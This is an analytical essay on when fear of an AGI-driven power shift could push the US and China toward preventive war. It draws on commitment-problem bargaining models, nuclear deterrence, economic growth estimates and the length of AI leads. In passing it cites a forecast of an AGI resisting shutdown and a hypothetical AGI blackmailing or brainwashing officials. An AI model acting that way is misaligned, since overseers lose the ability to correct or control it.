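# What Determines Whether Fear of an AGI-Driven Power Shift Leads to Conflict

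## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks and works with some autonomy. Leading laboratories in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some forecasters expect it to change the global balance of power radically. A government that believes this and expects its rival to build AGI first has a reason to act beforehand, through sabotage, cyberattack or open war, but it also has strong reasons not to. Governments faced this kind of choice long before AI, and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when the fear of becoming weaker is enough to make war seem worthwhile.

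Definitions of AGI vary. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which sets out a framework of the variables behind preventive war, uses nearly the same definition as the one above but leaves out autonomy. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and let each contributor choose a definition. Most contributors describe a system that does a general range of valuable or important tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. These definitions leave open how much military strength such a system would bring.

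A power shift is a change in the relative military or economic strength of two states. Instability means a higher chance of hostilities between states that would not otherwise occur. (AGI could also upset economies and institutions without any two states coming to blows, which is a different subject.)

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a preemptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Writers on AI often confuse the two. For example, the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, though the motive it describes is mainly preventive.

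Japan's leaders had a preventive motive in 1941. The United States had cut off their oil and was building a much larger navy, so waiting would worsen their odds, and in December they attacked. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) uses Germany in 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which made them willing to run a serious risk of a general war. Fearon does not claim that the fear was enough by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

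### The commitment problem

Fearon asks why states fight when both would do better to agree on whatever division of territory or influence a war would produce and avoid the destruction. A rising state has a particular interest in such a deal, because it does not want a war while it is still weak. The puzzle is why it doesn't simply offer its rival enough to keep the peace.

Fearon's answer is that the offer has to include promises about the future, which nobody can enforce. In 1914 Russia might have wanted to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder, and Austria-Hungary would have had little choice but to accept it. Everyone could see this in advance, so the promise was not worth making. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, meaning that both sides prefer some bargain to war, but one of them cannot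 bind itself to keep it.

In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, when the other side can dictate harsher terms. It can have this fear even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, in which the United States worried about the leverage Iraq would gain from controlling so much oil, although there was no prospect of an Iraqi invasion of America. In his model, war can follow without suspicion or hatred, even when the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly.

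The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to new demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to fight now. Fearon also suggests that the rising state could avoid war by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let a rival take compensating territory.

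### The condition in symbols

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let the total value of what the two states dispute, now and in all later periods, equal 1. The discount factor d is the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one, so the first period accounts for 1 − d of the total value and all later periods together account for d. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war today, and that chance will fall by D in the next period. War reduces the declining state's payoff by cA and the rising state's by cB, both as shares of the total value.

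Fighting now is worth p − cA to the declining state. Against this stands the best peace that the rising state can credibly offer. It can hand over everything in the first period, which is worth 1 − d. Later it will have a chance 1 − p + D of winning, so it will never settle for less than 1 − p + D − cB, and this leaves at most p − D + cB for its rival. The declining state fights if p − cA is greater than (1 − d) + d(p − D + cB), which rearranges to:

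dD > (1 − d)(1 − p) + cA + d·cB

If d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and war costs are 0.1 for each side, fighting now is worth 0.5 to the declining state. If that state expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.2, the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it stays at peace. If it expects a fall of 0.3, the best peace is worth only 0.46, so it fights. It switches from peace to war at an expected fall of about 0.26.

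If the costs are instead 0.5 each, as a stand-in for nuclear war, the threshold rises to 1.1. No shift can reach it, since a chance of 0.6 cannot fall by more than 0.6. The same is true whenever each side's expected costs exceed a quarter of everything at stake.

This result, however, optimistically assumes that the rising state will later take no more than it could get by fighting. In Fearon's own version, the rising state sets the later terms and leaves its rival just enough to prefer accepting them to fighting. The declining state then expects much less from the future, so much smaller shifts in power lead to war.

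| War cost to each side | Fall in the chance of winning above which no credible peace offer is enough (Powell) | Fall above which war follows if the rising state dictates later terms (Fearon) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 (impossible) | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 (impossible) | none |

*Calculated from the two conditions with d = 0.9 and p = 0.6.*

The last column hardly changes until the cost of war becomes extreme. A costly war is a bad option for the declining state today, but it will also be a bad option later, and the rising state can exploit that. The incentive to fight disappears only at a cost of 0.5, and only barely, because fighting and receiving everything for one period are then both worth 0.1 to the declining state. If a nuclear war would cost it more than 0.6, fighting has a negative value and no fear of decline can justify it. Below that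 level, much depends on how hard the rising state would bargain. A peaceful settlement exists everywhere between the two columns, but it requires the rising state to demand less than it could.

Speed matters as much as size, because D is the fall in a single period. If the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in six steps of 0.05, no step comes near the 0.26 threshold, and the rising state can keep offering enough to prevent war as it grows. The same fall in one step leads to war. Powell describes a related result for disputes over strategic territory. If each small concession changes the military odds only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and nobody fights, but bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. On this account, an AGI whose military effects spread over decades is much less dangerous than one whose effects arrive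 within months.

Preemptive war has a similar structure. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful settlement is stable if a state's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than the combined costs of war. Powell also treats this as a shift in power, because a state that does not attack gives its rival the advantage of surprise. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out a stable settlement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the value of striking first, they did not reason that war was unavoidable whatever they agreed. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war harder to manage.

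### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a total war in which the winner takes everything for good. A government worried about a rival's AGI also has options short of total war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, many of which an attacker could hope to keep secret. Such an attack may bring only a small fraction of the losses of a war, and also a small fraction of the gains if it only delays the rival by some months. The threshold of 1.1 is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a state would start a nuclear war over AGI than to doubt that it would sabotage a data centre, unless it expects the sabotage to escalate.

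Both governments in the model also know every number in it, which real governments do not, and Fearon treats private information as a separate cause of war. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not resolve this disagreement by sharing what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

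With AGI, even D, the most important number, is uncertain, because nobody has seen how much military strength the technology gives. A risk-neutral government counts a possible shift at its expected size, so an even chance of a fall of 0.5 counts as 0.25, just under the threshold in the example above. A modestly higher estimate of the odds would push the expected fall above the threshold. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a false belief in a coming breakthrough can provoke an attack just as a true one can.

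Better information would not always prevent war. In Powell's account of 1939, Britain moved towards war because it became more certain that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede.

The equations also leave out leaders who gain from a war whose burdens fall on others, and leaders who reason badly. Fearon set both aside to find out whether rational governments could still end up at war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient to explain it, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. The inequality is best used to see which changes make war more or less attractive, but it cannot give the probability of war.

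### Instability among the security problems of AGI

War between states is one of several dangers that defence planners associate with AGI. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, and his colleague Joel Predd sorted these dangers into five problems in a February 2025 paper. Mitre presented the five problems to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

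The first problem is a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives whoever gets it first a sudden and decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot respond in kind. The second is a systemic shift, in which wide adoption of AGI changes the balance of power, for instance by changing how well forces can hide from those searching for them. He notes that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. The third is that AGI could guide people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons such as advanced malware. The fourth is that an AGI might act independently enough to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme case resist being switched off.

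The fifth problem is instability. Mitre worries that the race itself, among companies as well as nations, could cause a conflict, and that perceptions of what AGI can do may matter as much as the technology. In the model, D comes from the first two problems. A wonder weapon would produce a large D in one step, while a systemic shift would produce a series of smaller ones. Non-expert weapon makers and uncontrolled AI do not shift power between two states as directly. But Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's summary of his remarks, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that races to be first with a wonder weapon gives its rival a stronger preventive motive.

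### The United States and China at the end of 2026

In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes AI. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He added that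 American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in chips. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese version is looser. In the Xinhua account carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), the two men were expected to meet again in Miami in December. A dialogue and an incident channel may reduce misunderstandings, but they do not bind either government on how it would use a lead, and Fearon argues that the lack of such a binding promise can lead to war.

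### Five factors

Five factors determine whether fear of AGI leads to an attack in such a setting. Most of them correspond to a term in the inequality.

1. The advantage that leaders expect from AGI. Its size and the speed of its arrival determine D, and an advantage that the rival can soon copy is worth less than a lasting one.
2. What each side can see of the other's progress. A government has to act on an estimate of D and of the date when the shift will come, and both may be badly wrong.
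3. Whether a preventive attack would work and what it would cost, which corresponds to p and cA. For sabotage, the relevant chance is that of delaying the rival by a useful amount of time.
4. What leaders think the rival intends. Fearon's model manages without this, because any state bargains harder once it is stronger. In practice a government that expects conquest has far more to lose from waiting than one that expects tougher trade terms.
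5. Whether the two sides can change the calculation. They can protect their AI projects, threaten retaliation or reassure each other, and they can try to write an agreement whose terms both are able to check. Only the last of these goes directly at the commitment problem, and it requires each side to let the other look at work that it would rather hide.

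## Estimating the military and economic advantage from AGI

How far AGI would shift power depends on how large an advantage it gives, how quickly the advantage arrives, and how long it lasts before the rival catches up. Size and speed determine D, the expected fall in the weaker side's chance of winning. Nobody can measure these quantities yet, but an analyst can break each one into parts, find the part a claim depends on, and check it against what engineers, economists and military historians know.

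### The claim that AGI would yield decisive weapons

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner: offensive military and cyber power that no other state can withstand, defences that hold even against a large nuclear strike, economic growth fast enough to redistribute world power, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. The claim about nuclear defence matters most. The major nuclear powers maintain forces meant to survive a first strike and retaliate, which strategists call a secure second-strike capability. While a country keeps this capability, a rival cannot conquer it without putting its own cities at risk, whatever other technology the rival has.

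Some writers think that AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* gives Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as the main example. They argue that a great power's progress towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could create a temporary opportunity for a disarming strike. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will undermine deterrence. But they think that if it did, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate the others, as they explained in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours.

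### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would produce a shift of this kind between nuclear powers. His chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its wealth, has not persuaded it to give them up.

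Economic and conventional military superiority are worth much less against a nuclear state than they used to be. Fearon compares conflict between great powers in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more about the issue as on which has the better army.

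To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroys practically all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops practically all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. He also objects to the common practice of crediting AGI with any ability that the laws of physics allow, because every countermeasure then has a counter-countermeasure and no policy makes sense. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information needed to compute how the coin would land.

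He makes one large exception for an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or the officers in charge of its nuclear weapons, which would defeat any precaution he can think of. He considers this fanciful, and adds that nuclear vulnerability might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

### Finding every weapon at once

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and silos almost simultaneously. Destroying almost all of them is hard, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the defender has 300 weapons, and each survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

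| Share of weapons destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Expected number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 0% | 3 | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |

*Illustrative calculation.*

Even the best case in the table leaves a one in four chance of losing at least one city. The calculation also favors the attacker by assuming that it knows these percentages, and Fearon's main point is that it could not. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target, so even a very capable AGI would have no reliable way to estimate the odds. The attacker's failures would also not be independent, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and one wrong assumption about how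 the enemy hides its launchers could spare a whole class of them.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Winter-Levy explains that radar hardly works under water, and that a modern submarine's quiet sounds are hard to pick out from the noise of tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because their crews cannot detect each other. AI could help find them by combining sonar with magnetic sensors that pick up a steel hull and satellite radar that may detect a faint wake on the surface, and underwater drones could patrol continuously. But the drones have limited endurance, and many sensors would have to sit in contested waters. The defender can also jam them or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's assessment that missile submarines are likely to remain a reliable retaliatory force for the next 20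 years and beyond.

AI has a better chance against mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and machine learning already does well at tasks like recognising a known vehicle in a huge set of images. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker destroys a launcher by bombarding the area where it might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed per target. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require matching the attacker's AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks, and movement at night or under cloud.

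Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes the most ambitious argument on the defender's side in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). An attacker has to merge contradictory readings from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture, a task called sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could do the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike, because information is missing and the number of possible explanations grows too fast. The defender can make the problem harder at will by adding decoys. Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist.

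Geist also argues that AI can deceive as well as detect. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which, according to a review in Insight Turkey, would combine faked images, spoofed signals and radar deception to exploit blind spots in an enemy's surveillance. A state that used AI to find launchers would then face AI-made evidence of launchers that do not exist. This argument does not depend on a proof of impossibility, and it is more persuasive than the claim about computability because the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure. But it assumes that the defender has reasonably good AI of its own, or at least good enough physical decoys.

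### Missile defence and nuclear command

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all within about half an hour. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could speed up tracking and help tell warheads from decoys. But to learn the difference, it would need data on what the decoys look like, which the other side can hide or falsify during its missile tests.

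The attacker has other options even if AI solves these problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and a weapon in partial orbit can approach from an unexpected direction. Fearon also points out that a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state that feared a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs and as Ukraine did with drones before attacking airfields deep inside Russia. If states responded this way, a nearly perfect missile defence would make the world more dangerous without making its owner safe.

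Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. An attacker might disable the networks through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response, without touching the weapons themselves. In the United States, these networks consist of more than 150 separate systems. Fearon replies that such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. The defender can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper.

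Winter-Levy adds that an intruder needs lasting access, which the defender may discover and could easily take for the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder also cannot test its malware on the real network. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack is therefore most useful for gaining minutes or hours for the rest of a first strike, which remains as hard as before.

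### Whether cheaper weapons would change the answer

Most of the obstacles above are partly financial. A state with enough sensors could watch much more of the ocean, and one with enough interceptors could waste some on decoys. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues on these grounds that AI could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the competition, but it wins if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile.

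Pimpale expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of about ten. In his view, the leader could then simultaneously build a dense network of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, swarms of underwater drones to follow any that are detected, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, and he thinks a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than the millions older plans would have killed, which would weaken the moral barrier against it.

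Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost reduction look optimistic. At two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, including materials, components, and the work of technicians and engineers. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that components are expensive largely because their makers have to recover research and testing costs, and that military products require extra paperwork and security clearances. But he is extrapolating from accounts and general trends, and nobody has yet cut the price of an interceptor this way.

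Physical limits on detecting submarines also remain. Radar satellites detect a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the laser satellites need clear weather and reach down about 200 metres. Pimpale concedes that satellites would give only temporary positions and that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. His argument also works only if the rival keeps paying the old prices for about a decade while the leader builds structures in orbit that everyone can see. Claiming that the lead would last that long needs much stronger support than claiming that the leader would get these capabilities first.

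Pimpale's argument shows that Fearon's conclusion holds for a defender who keeps adapting, and adaptation costs money. A rival with fewer submarines, a slower bureaucracy or a poorer economy could fall behind for some years. As a precedent, between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times much better at following Soviet submarines than most people realise, according to Winter-Levy, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet weapons at once.

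### What smaller gains could change

Strategists disagree about whether a strike that destroys 90 or 95 per cent of a nuclear arsenal is worth anything. Most academics think it isn't, because the remaining weapons would still do unacceptable damage. Even a 95 per cent effective strike would not change the stakes, according to the interview summary in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026). US governments have long taken a different view, called damage limitation. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and an enemy who believes that America could limit its losses will take American threats more seriously.

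In Fearon's auction, damage limitation reduces what one side stands to lose by bidding. It might let an American president run a higher risk over an issue that both sides care about, though it would not let the United States invade China. In the table above, raising the share of weapons destroyed from 90 to 99 per cent reduces the number that arrive from 30 to three, even though the chance of escaping unharmed rises only from practically zero to 5 per cent. A Chinese planner would probably notice that reduction, which an analyst who thinks only about perfect strikes would miss.

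Fearon thinks a leader whose first-strike prospects improved would be unlikely to launch a premeditated attack in the short run. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He also expects the threatened state to respond with more weapons or riskier practices. Some of these practices, such as driving launchers faster or letting junior officers decide to fire, make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, arguing that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Even a modest gain in first-strike ability could therefore raise the danger of war without giving anyone a usable advantage.

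AGI could most plausibly change who wins a war by improving conventional forces. Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. Fearon accepts that AGI could give a similar advantage in conflicts over territory that is not vital to a nuclear power. His main example is Taiwan. Many American ships, aircraft and bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and if China got much better targeting first, it could disable more of them at the start of an attack. The United States could reduce the danger by putting more of its conventional missiles on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, but this takes time, so speed would matter more here than in the nuclear case.

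Taiwan also shows why a single number can't capture the advantage from AGI. AGI might greatly shift the odds in a battle for the island while hardly affecting either country's ability to survive. A government that expected such a shift would fear losing Taiwan rather than being conquered, and it should not accept losses greater than Taiwan's value to it in order to stop the shift. A state that lost the conventional battle could still threaten to escalate, but its rival might doubt that it would risk its own cities for an island. The outcome would then depend on which side cared more about Taiwan.

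If each side's AI can get into the other's military networks, neither side can be sure that a complex operation will work, and Fearon thinks this could slightly favor peace. It would be dangerous if only one state could find every intruder in its own systems and disable the enemy's systems at the same moment. That could make its conventional forces much stronger for a while. Fearon says he does not know whether this is realistic.

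He expects AGI to favour the defender on land once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that deadlier. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026) gives planners a way to analyse a particular battle by asking how AI affects quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Burdette and his RAND colleagues conclude that American forces should use AI to field larger numbers, deceive the enemy, delegate command and withstand cyberattacks. The US military might have to change how it operates to get much of the benefit, and a rival that reorganised better could gain more even with weaker AI.

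### The economic advantage

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ unusually widely, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work will be automated. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in American productivity over ten years at no more than 0.66 per cent. He estimated that AI could help with about 20 per cent of the work in the economy, and expected firms to find it profitable to use AI for a little under a quarter of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. He assumed that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4 per cent, based on experiments with early language models. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent. Because he thought the remaining tasks would be harder, he lowered the figure to about 0.53 per cent.

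Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs describe the AI of 2023, not AGI. If AI took over half of all work and halved its cost, the same multiplication would give 25 per cent. (The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable for one this large.) His method also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that chatbots alone will change the balance of power, but it is little help in predicting the effects of a machine that can do any job.

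In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as rich economies do today, or roughly 30 per cent a year. They argue that if a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output less than doubles, because there are too few people to run the machines. If AI can replace people in nearly all work, a country can build more workers as it builds more machines. Doubling both then doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling. Some of the new AI workers also do research, which makes all the others more productive.

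Suppose, in a simple growth model, that a country invests a quarter of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. If annual output equals a third of the capital stock, roughly as in rich countries today, capital grows by about 3 per cent a year. For growth of 30 per cent, annual output would have to be about 1.4 times the capital stock, or some four times today's ratio. A country could reach that ratio only if computers and robots were cheap enough to pay for themselves within a year or so.

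The main objection to predictions of explosive growth is that bottlenecks would limit it. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of all work for free, people have to do the other 20 per cent, and the economy needs both in fixed proportions. Output can then rise at most fivefold, once everyone has moved into the remaining work. That would be an enormous gain, but a one-time one. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they do not think high confidence in it is justified. They leave open how strictly governments would regulate, how tight the physical bottlenecks would be, and how fast automation could proceed.

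The balance of power depends only on the difference between the two countries' growth rates. If the leader grew by 30 per cent a year and its rival by 3 per cent, the leader's economy would double relative to its rival's in three years and roughly triple in five. If both countries adopted the same AI within a few months of each other, the ratio between their economies would barely change, however rich they both became. On Acemoglu's figures, even a country that kept AI entirely to itself for ten years would gain too little to notice.

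A larger economy does not directly give a country power over a nuclear state. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output and still cannot make it do much. Growth would help a state mainly by paying for the expensive projects that Pimpale describes. After five years of 30 per cent growth, an economy would be almost four times as large and could buy a multi-trillion-dollar missile shield with a modest share of its income. Economic growth is therefore probably the slowest way AGI could threaten nuclear deterrence, but also the hardest for a lagging rival to block with decoys and netting.

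### From a capability to factories and forces

Even if an AGI designs an excellent drone swarm, people must still build the factories, secure the materials, train the units and work out how commanders will use the new weapon. Fearon stresses that these steps involve thousands of decisions by people who disagree and who know things they do not share, and that an AGI cannot resolve these difficulties by computation alone. He suspects that AGI's most important military effect will be to benefit whichever country best uses it to reform its defence industry, a task that depends more on government and society than on the AI.

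Experts give different dates partly because they are forecasting different steps. In the same collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after that to absorb it. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because AI could do office work in 2027 and still not change what an army can do until the late 2030s. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts two views. In the "normal technology" view, AI will spread slowly and unevenly through institutions, as steam and electricity did. In the other, AI will become an autonomous power. The report advises governments to choose policies that would hold up under either view.

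The delay depends on how AGI is used. Uses that need only software on existing computers could arrive within weeks, while those that need mines, factories or launch sites will take years.

| Use of AGI | What the state must add | Likely delay | Would a rival notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence already collected | Software and computers | Weeks to months | Probably not |
| Cyber operations | Software and access to the target | Weeks to months | Perhaps only after an attack |
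| Better targeting for existing missiles | Software, data links and training | Months to years | Partly |
| Mass production of drones or missiles | Factories, materials and trained units | Years | Yes |
| Ocean surveillance or missile defence | Satellites, sensors and interceptors | Years to decades | Yes |
| Much faster economic growth | Data centres, power stations and robots | Years | Yes |

*The delays are rough judgements based on the arguments in this section.*

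Winter-Levy highlights the first row. A country that suddenly got much better at reading its existing satellite data could learn to track mobile launchers without building anything, so its rival would not know that it had to adapt. He thinks the critical question is whether AI progresses faster than the other side adapts. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens. He still expects testing, doctrine and political caution to slow any leader who wanted to use that window, because a mistake could mean nuclear retaliation. The uses that would arrive fastest are also among the least decisive, since finding launchers or disabling a network is only one part of a disarming strike.

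### How long a lead lasts

Followers have been catching up quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is also a rough estimate of the gap between the US and China. A more direct comparison, Epoch AI's *Chinese AI Models Have Lagged the US Frontier by 7 Months on Average Since 2023* (2026), found gaps of four to 14 months. Both estimates rest on broad sets of tests, and the gap may be larger in a particular field such as cyber operations, which would matter more to a defence ministry than the average. Laboratories may also have better models that they have not released.

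A lead in models is not yet a lead in forces. Let L be the leader's head start in AI, and let T1 and T2 be the times that the leader and the follower need to turn the same capability into working forces. The period in which only the leader has those forces is

W = L + T2 − T1

If L is four months and both countries need five years, W is four months. If the follower needs a year longer, W rises to 16 months. If the follower needs a year less, W is minus eight months, which means the follower has the new forces first. With leads this short, differences in adoption easily outweigh the head start. Mueller suggests that China may be counting on this. Its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy or steal the results and use them more effectively. A government with that plan would have little reason to attack American laboratories.

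Four months is also far too short to complete the projects that Pimpale's argument depends on. If China got comparable AI a few months after the United States, its costs would also start to fall long before the United States finished building a network of interceptors. An AGI monopoly would last only if something stopped the follower from catching up.

AI research done by AI is the most commonly cited way a short lead could become a large advantage. If the leader's systems can improve themselves, the leader can run thousands of artificial researchers while its rival still relies mostly on people. The lead might stay the same length in months but contain much more progress. If research speeds up tenfold, a four-month lead contains 40 months of progress at the old speed.

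Whether research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. If AI does all the research, better software also means more research, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows down. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time, and if r is 2, 29 per cent less. When r is above 1, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader falls further and further behind in ability.

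This calculation assumes that computing power does not limit the research. In practice, AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and more ideas help little without the chips to test them. A country with fewer chips could also run fewer artificial researchers, so a large American advantage in chips could stretch a short lead into a long one. Theft would shorten the lead if the follower had enough chips to run the stolen model, because copying it would give the follower most of the leader's accumulated progress at once.

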